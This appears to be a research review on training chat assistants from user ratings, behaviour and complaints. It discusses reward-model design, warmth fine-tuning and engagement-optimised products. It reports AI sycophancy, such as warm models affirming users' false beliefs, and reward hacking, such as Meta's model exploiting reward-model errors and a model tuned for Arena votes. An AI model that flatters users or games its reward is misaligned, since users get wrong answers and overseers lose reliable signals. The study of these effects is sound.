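Language models are a cheap and consistent alternative to experts, but their agreement with experts can vary widely by language. Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 matched the annotators' average on endorsement with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65. *HealMed* (2026) compared a language model's scores with medical experts' scores for 45 answers in each of three languages. The concordance, another measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and 0.11 in Japanese. A developer who validated such a judge in one language and used it in another could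 be calibrating user ratings against scores that are close to noise.

Many moral and personal questions may have no gold label. Chi and colleagues note that endorsing the user is sometimes right, as when someone has treated the user unfairly, and an expert who reads only the user's account can't know whether that happened. *CleanRM* has the same problem in its illustration, which assumes that the true preference is for practical help and treats a rater who prefers reassurance as a source of noise. But a grieving user who wants reassurance has made no mistake. Correcting that rating would replace the user's preference with the researchers', which is an ethical choice as well as a statistical one.

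Experts can still answer a narrower question. Chi and colleagues suggest asking whether a reply treats an uncertain interpretation as settled or leaves room for others. An expert can answer this without knowing who was right in the quarrel, so annotators might agree more often, though nobody has yet shown that they do.

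## Can users decide style while others decide substance?

Calibration is meant to correct users' mistakes about whether an answer is right. A developer can instead use their ratings only to judge style. This seems workable for qualities such as layout. It is harder for warmth and confidence, because a model that learns to sound warmer or more certain may also change the substance of its answers.

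### Reward models with several scores

A reward model that gives several scores has a separate small output layer for each, all on top of the same language model. Each layer learns from labels for one quality, such as correctness, tone or length.

NVIDIA researchers developed an early version, SteerLM, in 2023. They trained a model to predict ratings of qualities such as humour and creativity, used it to label a large set of conversations, and fine-tuned an assistant with those labels written into the prompts. A user could then get a funnier answer by requesting a higher humour score. Annotators for the company's HelpSteer dataset, from the same year, scored about 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2 followed in 2024 with the same five scales. A reward model trained on these labels outputs five scores, and the developer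 chooses how much weight each gets in the total. A negative weight on verbosity, for example, favours the shorter of two equally correct answers.

ArmoRM (2024) scores a response on 19 qualities and uses a second, smaller network to set their weights from the prompt, so a medical question and a poem can get different weights. ODIN (2024) addresses only length. It splits the reward into two scores, trains their sum on ordinary preference pairs, and pushes whatever correlates with length into one of them. The developer then trains the assistant only on the other score. Hosking and colleagues cite two more methods from 2023. One breaks an overall preference into interpretable features and learns how to combine them, and the other gives separate rewards to individual passages of a response.

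These methods separate the qualities of a response, but they don't by themselves assign different qualities to different judges. HelpSteer's annotators, for example, scored both correctness and verbosity. To let users judge only style, a developer would train the style score on users' feedback and the correctness score on gold labels, then decide how to combine the two.

### A weighted sum or a gate

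Suppose, with invented scores, that a wrong but flattering answer gets 0.9 for style and 0.2 for correctness, while a correct but plainer one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If style has weight w and correctness has weight 1 − w, the totals are

wrong answer = 0.2 + 0.7w and correct answer = 0.9 − 0.3w.

The totals are equal when w is 0.7, so the wrong answer wins once style counts for more than 70%.

A gate works differently. Responses first have to pass a correctness check, and style ranks only those that pass. With a pass mark of 0.5, one way to write this is

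reward = correctness score if it is below 0.5, and 1 + style score otherwise.

Then any response that passes scores higher than any that fails. Failing responses still get different rewards, so the assistant can learn to make a bad answer less wrong.

The table compares the two designs. The last column uses the earlier formula for training with an optimisation pressure of 4, assuming that all responses resemble one of these two and that 20% are wrong before training.

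| Method | Wrong, flattering answer | Correct, plainer answer | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, style counts for 30% | 0.41 | 0.81 | 5% |
| Sum, style counts for 50% | 0.55 | 0.75 | 10% |
| Sum, style counts for 70% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 20% |
| Sum, style counts for 90% | 0.83 | 0.63 | 36% |
| Gate | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.1% |

The gate does best, partly because this formula adds a full point for passing. Han and colleagues proposed a similar gate for Meta's heart reactions, which would count only for responses that already scored well on helpfulness.

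A gate ignores differences in accuracy among the responses that pass. A partly correct answer scoring 0.6 for correctness and 0.9 for style would beat the fully correct one. A weighted sum would prefer the correct answer if style had less than half the weight. Raising the pass mark to 0.8 would fix this case, but on difficult questions almost every response might then fail, and users' ratings would have no influence.

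The bigger difficulty is that many conversations have no correctness score to use as a gate. Letting through all advice about a family quarrel, for example, puts users back in charge of the conversations where their approval is least reliable, but if developers block it all, they learn nothing from users about how to give such advice. Chi and colleagues suggested asking experts a narrower question, whether a reply treats an uncertain interpretation as settled, and that question might serve as a gate here.

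### Extracting a taste in style from overall ratings

A thumbs-up covers the whole response, so a developer who wants only the user's style preferences has to separate them from the user's other reasons for the rating. One way is to ask users to choose between two wordings of the same content. Another is to estimate from existing votes how much each feature of style contributed. LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, did this for the opposite purpose in *Does style matter?* (2024), to rank models as if style did not count.

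The group added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of model A − strength of model B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄).

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the weight voters seem to give that feature. The features were length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The group divided each difference by the total for both answers, because 20 extra words matter much more in a short answer than in a long one. It then put the features on a common scale.

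Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. By the formula, an answer one unit longer on the common scale and otherwise equal would win 56% of the time. When the group left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers contain more lists.

Controlling for style changed the positions of some models considerably. The table gives ranks before and after.

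| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

Arena's follow-up on sentiment (2025) added emojis and tone to the features it controlled for. It used a language model to classify each chatbot's tone, with instructions to ignore the subject. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking once the analysis controlled for these features. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the site's operators said Meta should have made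 it clearer that the experimental Llama was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". One would expect its fall if optimising for votes had improved its style more than its substance, though the analysis can't establish that.

A developer could reverse this method by keeping the style weights as the users' contribution to the reward and taking everything else from experts and checks. The users' contribution would be easy to inspect because it would be a handful of numbers. But the weights reflect more than taste. LMSYS points out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for good reasoning. An assistant rewarded for length could simply pad its answers. ODIN would risk the opposite mistake, because its quality score can't easily reward improvements that require length.

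Tone has the same problem, and there it matters more for sycophancy. If cheerful replies also tend to agree with the user, and agreement isn't in the formula, the weight on cheerfulness will include some of the voters' liking for agreement. A developer who kept that weight as a style preference would reintroduce the bias. The developer could reduce the problem by grading each reply for agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did in their audit, and adding that grade to the formula. The developer could then discard the weight on agreement and keep the weight on tone.

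### How style affects judgements of accuracy

The division of labour also requires a correctness score that style doesn't influence, and people find that hard to give. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues described earlier, crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in assertive responses.

The same study found that the problem extends beyond assertiveness. The team collected 900 responses to three kinds of task: summarising news, describing products and giving instructions. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error, and a different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The team estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less. Overall ratings are therefore a poor guide to the errors that a developer most needs to find.

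The team also mixed in responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a poor first impression affected the other judgements. If so, when one person gives five separate scores, as in HelpSteer, those scores will partly reflect a general impression. Using separate raters for correctness would help, provided they have the time and knowledge to check it.

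The questions raters are asked can change their ratings. Raters who checked a response for errors before scoring it gave overall scores that matched the errors more closely than raters who only gave a score. A paid annotator can work through a checklist first, but a user who presses a feedback button in passing won't.

These effects can make the gate fail. Suppose the wrong answer in the invented example sounds so assured that the people labelling correctness give it 0.6 instead of 0.2. It now passes the gate and wins on style. With the same pressure and starting rate as before, wrong answers rise from 20% to 45%. A weighted sum with 30% of the weight on style would still score the correct answer higher, 0.81 to 0.69, and wrong answers would fall to about 13%. A gate is therefore better if the correctness score is reliable. Otherwise, a sum with a modest weight on style is safer.

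A language model could replace people in grading correctness, but it may have similar weaknesses. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) cites work by Feuer and colleagues in which such judges often favoured pleasing responses over factual ones. Checking responses against a known answer, where one exists, avoids this problem.

Hosking and colleagues also found what they call preliminary evidence that quality and assertiveness can vary separately. Raters saw Cohere's Command 52B as less assertive than Meta's Llama 2 13B at the same level of quality. Llama 2 was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, while Command was fine-tuned on preference scores. The team suggests that reinforcement learning may have increased assertiveness more than quality, though the two models also differed in other ways.

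### Training a model to sound warm

Changing the style of training examples can affect what a model says later, even if every example has a perfect correctness label. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses, taken from conversations that users had shared publicly, to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

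The team tested the original and warm versions of each model on questions with known answers in four areas. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the area. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. An Oxford Internet Institute summary (2026) uses the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack as an example. Most models confirm that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

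The gap grew when the researchers added a personal remark or a wrong guess to the question. The figures below come from several statistical analyses, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the assistant | 5.2 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
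| An incorrect belief | 11.0 |
| An incorrect belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average for plain questions was 7.4. The average is a better guide to the general effect of warmth training, because the larger figures come from the conditions in which it did the most damage. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's incorrect belief.

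Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. Warm responses were shorter, but the average increase fell only to 7.0 points after controlling for length. The team also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so changing a model's style doesn't always reduce its accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

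General tests would not have revealed the problem. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on broad knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training did make models easier to trick into harmful output, perhaps because they tested safety differently. To find out whether this came from warmth itself or from how researchers build the data, they had a model rewrite the user's messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm replies that calm the situation down. This reduced the vulnerability in experiments on four models. Their work concerns safety, not accuracy, but it suggests that a model can learn warmth from examples in which the assistant doesn't simply go along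 with the user.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether a gate can let users decide style while others decide substance. Their fine-tuning used no reward signal, and no check penalised the warm models for wrong answers. They also defined warmth to include "validating language" along with empathy, informal wording and words such as "we", so some of the rewritten responses may have endorsed users a little more than the originals did. The team compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals to confirm that the content had been preserved. They show that a developer who trains for warmth without also protecting accuracy is likely to lose some accuracy. They propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but regard it as an open question whether either would preserve both.

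### When instructions about tone reward agreement

If a language model scores the style of responses, somebody has to write its instructions, and an instruction about tone can turn into one about agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this in the experiment described earlier, training Llama 3.2 3B with an AI judge instead of human raters.

The researchers chose values that were likely to produce the effect. They started with 3,602 values that earlier researchers had catalogued in real conversations with AI, and had Claude 4 Sonnet rate how far a judge that overweighted each one would push a model toward sycophancy. For the 200 highest-rated values, they asked Claude whether a judge that prized the value would pick the sycophantic or the appropriate reply in each of 20 test scenarios. From the values that most favoured sycophancy, they selected 20 that differed in meaning, giving preference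 to those common in real conversations.

Claude Opus then wrote a rubric, a set of grading instructions, for each value. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but several rubrics rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric penalised responses that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rubric favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Both values sound like matters of tone, but these instructions concern the substance of a response.

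Rubrics that emphasised the values led to about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that emphasised their opposites (39.88% against 36.93%). A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89%, so emphasising the values added about 2 points and emphasising their opposites removed about 1. The opposite rubrics often included instructions to reward corrections, so the 3-point gap compares encouraging agreement with discouraging it. The largest gap between a pair of models was 6 points, for supportiveness.

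The wording of the rubrics generally explains the mixed results for the 20 randomly chosen values. The self-expression rubric asked for responses that make the user feel "understood and validated", and emphasising this value increased inappropriate agreement compared with emphasising its opposite. Emphasising clinical precision reduced inappropriate agreement, and its rubric penalised reassurance in place of accuracy. The experiment shows that careless instructions can teach a model to agree, but not how often they do so in commercial training. It also used only one small model and one training method.

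Before using a style score, a developer can test whether it also rewards agreement. For each of a few hundred prompts in which the user is wrong, the developer writes four replies: a warm correction, a blunt correction, a warm endorsement and a blunt endorsement. A score that measures only warmth should rate the two warm replies about equally and both above the blunt ones. If the warm endorsement consistently scores higher than the warm correction, the score also rewards agreement, and the size of the gap indicates how much. Cheng and colleagues varied approval and warmth independently in one of their experiments on personal conflicts, so it is possible to write such replies.

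Some qualities don't fit this test because changing them changes the claim. "This is almost certainly a virus" and "this might be a virus" differ in tone, but they also give different probabilities, and a user who prefers the confident version has no special knowledge of which is accurate. Experts or checks should therefore decide how certain an answer sounds, even though raters treat confidence as part of its style. Length is partly a matter of taste, but a user who gets a shorter answer may not know that it left out a warning. The reply "you were right to be angry" combines warmth with a verdict. A developer can usually replace it with something like "I can see why that made you angry", which is as warm and leaves the verdict open. Users may like the second version less, and a style score trained on their ratings would then push the assistant back toward the first.

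## Is what users do better evidence than the ratings they give?

Ratings come from the few users who give them, even when developers use them only to judge style. Behaviour covers far more conversations but isn't necessarily less biased. It probably favours agreement less than ratings do when the user's action depends on whether the answer worked, but the bias towards agreement may be just as strong when the action shows only that the user enjoyed the conversation.

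### What each signal records

A developer who trains on behaviour has to guess why users acted, and an assistant can learn to get users to take those actions without being more useful.

| Signal | Who supplies it | What it may mean | How an assistant could increase it without helping more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | The few users who choose to rate | The answer helped, or it pleased | Flattery and warm goodbyes |
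| Copying an answer | Users who need the text elsewhere | The text was usable | Writing finished text when a question would help more |
| Praise or complaint in the next message | Users who carry on the conversation | The answer did or didn't meet the request | Giving in when the user objects |
| Writing another message | Users who stay | Interest, or an unsolved problem | Ending every reply with a question |
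| Returning another day | Users who come back | Usefulness, habit or dependence | Encouraging attachment |
| Accepting suggested code | Programmers | The code worked, or looked as if it would | Suggesting only short, obvious code |

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) groups likes with copying and sharing as implicit feedback, and Han and colleagues likewise call hearts implicit. A claim that "implicit feedback" works may therefore rest partly on explicit ratings.

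Behaviour data also over-represents heavy users, because they produce more of it. A single action is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a paper on small models that learn from their users, points out that research on clicks treats them as relative preferences for this reason. A click on one search result shows that the user preferred it to the others on the page, but the result may still be poor. A chatbot usually shows one answer, so there is nothing to compare it with.

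### Correcting for answers that nobody copies

In a hypothetical example, users copy good code 40% of the time, good advice 4% of the time, and bad answers never. A reward model trained to predict copying would score good advice a tenth as high as good code. It might also push the assistant to turn advice into something people copy, such as a ready-made message to send.

Wang and colleagues point out that a missing action doesn't mean dissatisfaction, because a user can read a useful answer and close the window. They also note that some kinds of response prompt actions more often than others, so the developer can't correct for missing actions by assuming that the same share of all uncopied answers was good.

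Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies an answer only if the answer was satisfactory and the user was inclined to act. A copied answer is therefore certainly satisfactory. An uncopied one may have been poor, or good but of a kind that this user wouldn't copy. Two small networks on top of a language model estimate these possibilities. One gives q, the probability that the answer was satisfactory, and the other gives t, the probability that the user was inclined to act. For an uncopied answer,

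probability that it was satisfactory = q(1 − t) / (1 − qt).

In the example, q is 0.5 for both kinds of answer. An uncopied code answer has a 38% chance of being good (0.3/0.8), and an uncopied piece of advice has a 49% chance (0.48/0.98), so the missing copy is almost no evidence against the advice. Training then labels each copied answer 1 and each uncopied answer with its probability of being good. The average label is 0.5 for both code and advice, so the tenfold gap disappears. The networks' estimates improve together as training repeats these steps.

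Wang and colleagues prove that this gives the right training loss on average if the estimated probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet, because copy rates determine only the product of q and t. Users in the example copy 2% of all the advice, which could mean that half the advice is good and users copy 4% of the good advice, or that 5% is good and they copy 40% of it. A developer could tell these cases apart by asking a random sample of users who copied nothing whether the answer had helped.

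The team tested the method on the three public datasets that Pan and colleagues used for CleanRM. They turned the labels into yes/no judgements, gave each response an artificial chance of prompting an action, and hid the positive labels of responses that prompted no action. The table shows R² on unmodified test data.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every response without an action as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
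| Best of the rival methods | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Removing either half of the correction lowered R² on PKU-SafeRLHF by 0.10 to 0.14. ImplicitRM's advantage over the simplest method was largest when user actions were rare, as is usual in a product. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when 10% of good responses prompted an action and 0.10 when 90% did. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on HarmBench was 0.838 after training with the simplest method's reward model, 0.906 with the best rival's and 0.926 with ImplicitRM's.

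Nobody in this experiment copied anything, so it shows only that the correction works when behaviour follows the assumed pattern. ImplicitRM's assumption that a copy means satisfaction could also reward sycophancy. Someone who receives a glowing review of a flawed business plan may well copy it to show a partner, and ImplicitRM would count that review as certainly good. The method corrects for who acts and when, but not for any preference for agreement among those who act.

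### Feedback inside follow-up messages

A follow-up message is more informative than a copy because the user often explains what was wrong. To find such messages, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations and asked it to label each later user message as praise, one of four kinds of complaint, or no feedback. They also labeled 108 conversations themselves, drawn from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log collected through Chatbot Arena. They had marked 61% of the messages that GPT-4o-mini marked as feedback, but it found only 36% of the messages that they had marked.

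Praise was poor evidence that an answer was good. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found that users tended to praise the assistant for answering requests it should have refused. In the LMSYS log, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. When the team trained the small model Vicuna-7B to imitate praised answers and avoid criticised ones, its score on long, realistic questions fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat.

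The main experiment used the content of complaints instead. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 20,000 answers that users had complained about, basing each rewrite on the original answer and the complaint. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the rewritten answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on answers that GPT-4o-mini had written from scratch to randomly chosen requests. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions averaging about 90 tokens (word fragments), and WildBench, whose questions come from real users and average about 500 tokens.

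| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, random requests | MT-Bench, complaints | WildBench, random requests | WildBench, complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Training on complaints helped on the short questions in three of four cases and hurt on the long ones in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on a model's failures may improve it on easy tasks but not on much harder ones. They also suggest that the long questions state clearly what the user wants, while complaints teach a model to guess what the user left out. For example, if a user asks for a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis, the training example shows an assistant adding the label unprompted. This helps with vague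 requests, but an assistant that has learned to guess may depart from precise instructions. The team didn't test either explanation.

The experiment also treated users' complaints as correct. If a user rejects a true correction, the rewritten answer may endorse the user's mistake, and fine-tuning would then teach the assistant to endorse it before anyone objects. A developer would have to check disputed facts before using such complaints.

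### Can a language-model judge replace the user?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback looked unhelpful in earlier work because the language models that judged the results failed to detect the improvement. To test this, they used Gemini 3 Flash to plant errors in good answers to 500 hard questions. The model changed each answer in four ways: swapping cause and effect, removing a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical step. It also wrote the short complaint a user might send, such as "Other way around, X causes Y."

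Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each faulty answer, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether the error was gone. In a separate comparison, it chose between the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The last column covers only cases in which the revision made with the complaint fixed the error and the other didn't, so a good judge should always prefer the revision made with the complaint.

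| Answers | Model revising them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Even after a bare complaint such as "Nope", the models fixed 3 to 10 percentage points more of the planted errors. The judge did worst when the revising model was nearly as capable as the judge. When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions of planted errors, it preferred the fixed answer 68% of the time, compared with 81% for the stronger judge. Models evidently struggle to recognise corrections they couldn't have made alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that revisions without feedback contained more style changes, which the judge seemed to favour.

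This is a good reason not to replace users entirely with language-model judges. A judge can grade many more answers, but it is likely to miss the errors that similar models make, and users' complaints are most valuable for those errors. The finding may also partly explain the disappointing result on long questions, where GPT-4 did the scoring. That is a guess, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and didn't train a model.

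The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the table suggests. The automated check for fixed errors agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). The study also provides little evidence about mistaken users. In the planted-error test, the complaint was always right. In the real conversations, "fixed" meant that the new answer did what the user had asked, so an assistant that gave in to a wrong objection could pass. The researchers did remove complaints that were only personal wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, and kept the 48% that Gemini 3 Flash classified as likely to improve the answer for anyone. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of those decisions.

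A developer could instead show the judge what the user wrote. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of rewritten answer for LMSYS responses that users had criticised. A reward model given only the original request preferred the rewrite based on the complaint 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. On WildChat it rose from 9% to 44%. The complaint gives the judge information it would otherwise lack, and the developer can instruct the judge to reject complaints that are wrong.

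### Products trained on engagement

Several developers have trained or selected chatbots using signs that people enjoyed talking to them. An early example, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), rewarded chatbots for long conversations, long replies from users, and signs of laughter such as "lol". The chatbots trained on laughter became "extremely supportive and cheerful" compared with the others. They hadn't been rewarded directly for being supportive, but it apparently made users more likely to laugh.

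Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' interactions with chatbots on the Chai platform. The reward model rejected low-scoring responses before users saw them, leaving the chatbot unchanged. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this filtering lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%.

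The most detailed account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked responses by how engaging they were. The team also trained models to predict behaviour and ratings, including whether a user would write again within ten minutes. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased both how regularly and how much people used the characters, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

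Despite this success, Nie and colleagues concluded that the models of user signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and thanks are common, and the team links this to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Users also tended to rate the final answer and not the clarifying questions, so the model came to favour long answers over questions. The balance of positive and negative signals differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could score the type of conversation instead of the response. The models also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages.

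Meta therefore used two of these predictions, for continuing and for a thumbs-up, only to help rank candidate responses for fine-tuning. It also limited how strongly it optimised. The twelfth version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but in only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. When Meta released this version, usage fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

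Nie and colleagues don't report whether the characters became more likely to endorse users' mistakes. Over the 15 versions, the share of responses with a positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. Some of that is probably a welcome drop in needless lecturing, and some could be a loss of justified challenges, but the reported measures don't separate the two. Most of the training also relied on annotators' preferences, so these changes aren't clean evidence about the effects of training on users' behaviour.

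### Does behaviour favour agreement less?

None of these deployments tests this directly, but the experiments by Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts offer some evidence. In all three, approval from the assistant raised participants' stated likelihood of using it again by more than it raised their ratings of its responses. Participants reported intentions, not actual visits, but the results suggest that a developer who replaces thumbs ratings with return visits could keep the bias toward agreement or even strengthen it. The same problem applies to Meta's choice of hearts because they predicted later activity, and to OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, if the company measures satisfaction largely by whether people return.

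Engagement signals can introduce a different bias. Training on hearts led Meta's assistant to say goodbye too early, but a signal based on the user's next message would reward anything that prolongs the conversation, including a cliffhanger or a provocative remark. Combining the two signals might offset some of these biases, but both could still reward agreement.

One way to limit the damage is to optimise engagement together with measures of the user's welfare. The researchers behind Ash, a mental-health chatbot, take this approach in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). They include retention in the reward and use welfare-related signals to constrain how the chatbot may increase it. For offline comparisons, they continue 1,500 real conversations with simulated users and use a model to predict whether each user would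 return. These predictions can't show whether users would return because they were recovering or because they had become dependent.

Behaviour is most useful when it follows a result that the user can check. Based on its experiments, *Learning through Discernment* recommends trusting a user's verdict only in such cases, ignoring unclear reactions and adding verified outcomes where they exist. It also proposes that a model could learn by predicting users' next actions, such as a purchase, a return, an edit or a cancellation. For example, a programmer who accepts a code suggestion may only think that it looks right, but one who keeps it after running the tests has learned whether it works, and flattery can't change the test results.

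Many conversations that involve a user's beliefs have no such result. Someone who asks whether they were right to break off contact with a friend may copy the answer, thank the assistant and return the next day without learning whether the advice was good. A developer could ask such users weeks later how things turned out, but many wouldn't reply, and those who did would know only their own side of what happened.

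## When does correcting user feedback become paternalism?

A user who presses thumbs-up expresses a preference, and a developer who discounts that rating decides that the preference should count for less. Whether this is paternalism depends on what the user approved of, why the developer discounted the rating, and what users know and can choose.

### Dworkin's definition

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), Gerald Dworkin proposes that one person acts paternalistically toward another if the act interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, the other hasn't consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do the other good. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a standard example.

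Paternalism, as Dworkin defines it, involves acting without the person's consent, and discounting a user's rating usually meets this condition. He distinguishes acting without consent from acting against someone's wishes, so the condition covers people who don't know what is happening. Few people who press a feedback button know how the developer will weigh their rating.

It is less clear that correcting feedback restricts anyone's liberty. The user still gets an answer and can ask for a different one. Dworkin describes a father who distrusts one child's financial sense and leaves the money to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. Dworkin sees no interference with liberty there, because the child had no legal claim to the inheritance. Users likewise have no obvious claim to have a company train on their ratings. They have a stronger complaint if the company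 got those ratings by falsely promising to use them to shape the assistant, because Dworkin counts lying as a clear case of interference.

The developer's motive often fails the third condition too. Each rating shapes a model that other people use, so a developer may discount it mainly for their sake. Discounting ratings can also protect people who don't use the model, and protecting them isn't paternalism. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, replies that expressed approval made participants less willing to repair a relationship, which also affects the other person in the conflict.

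By this definition, discarding a rating is rarely paternalistic in itself. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, defines the term more broadly as acting for another person's good without their consent, and adds that paternalists suppose they can make wiser decisions than the people they act for. A developer who discounts users' approval for their own good fits this description fairly well. Under either definition, the developer is replacing users' judgement with its own, usually without telling them.

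Leaving the ratings alone can also lead to paternalism. Dworkin's examples of paternalism include a teacher who is less than honest with a student about his lack of philosophical ability, and a physician who tells a widow that her husband died instantly when he didn't. An assistant that praises a weak essay to spare the writer's feelings treats the writer in much the same way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argue that any arrangement of options makes some choices more likely, as when a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. A developer that trains on ratings likewise has to decide how much weight to give them, and giving them full weight isn't neutral.

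### Whose judgement should count?

Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on hearts, argued for trusting users because they represent an assistant's public better than annotators do. Their data offer some support. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher in a user's first-day feedback was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, after adjusting for factors such as how many messages the user had sent. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

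People also have a claim to make their own mistakes. The philosopher John Stuart Mill held that a person's way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, even if someone else could design a better one. If he was right, an assistant's help is valuable partly because it serves the person's own choices, and that value is lost when the assistant instead gives people what an expert thinks they need.

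The weak point in Meta's argument is that people who leave hearts may not represent users any better than annotators do. Hearts are rare and are concentrated in emotional uses. Han and colleagues say they don't claim to optimise users' true satisfaction, and their retention figures can't distinguish people the chatbot helped from people who simply enjoy chatbots. These problems are at least as good a reason to collect better evidence from users, for example by asking a random sample, as to rely on experts.

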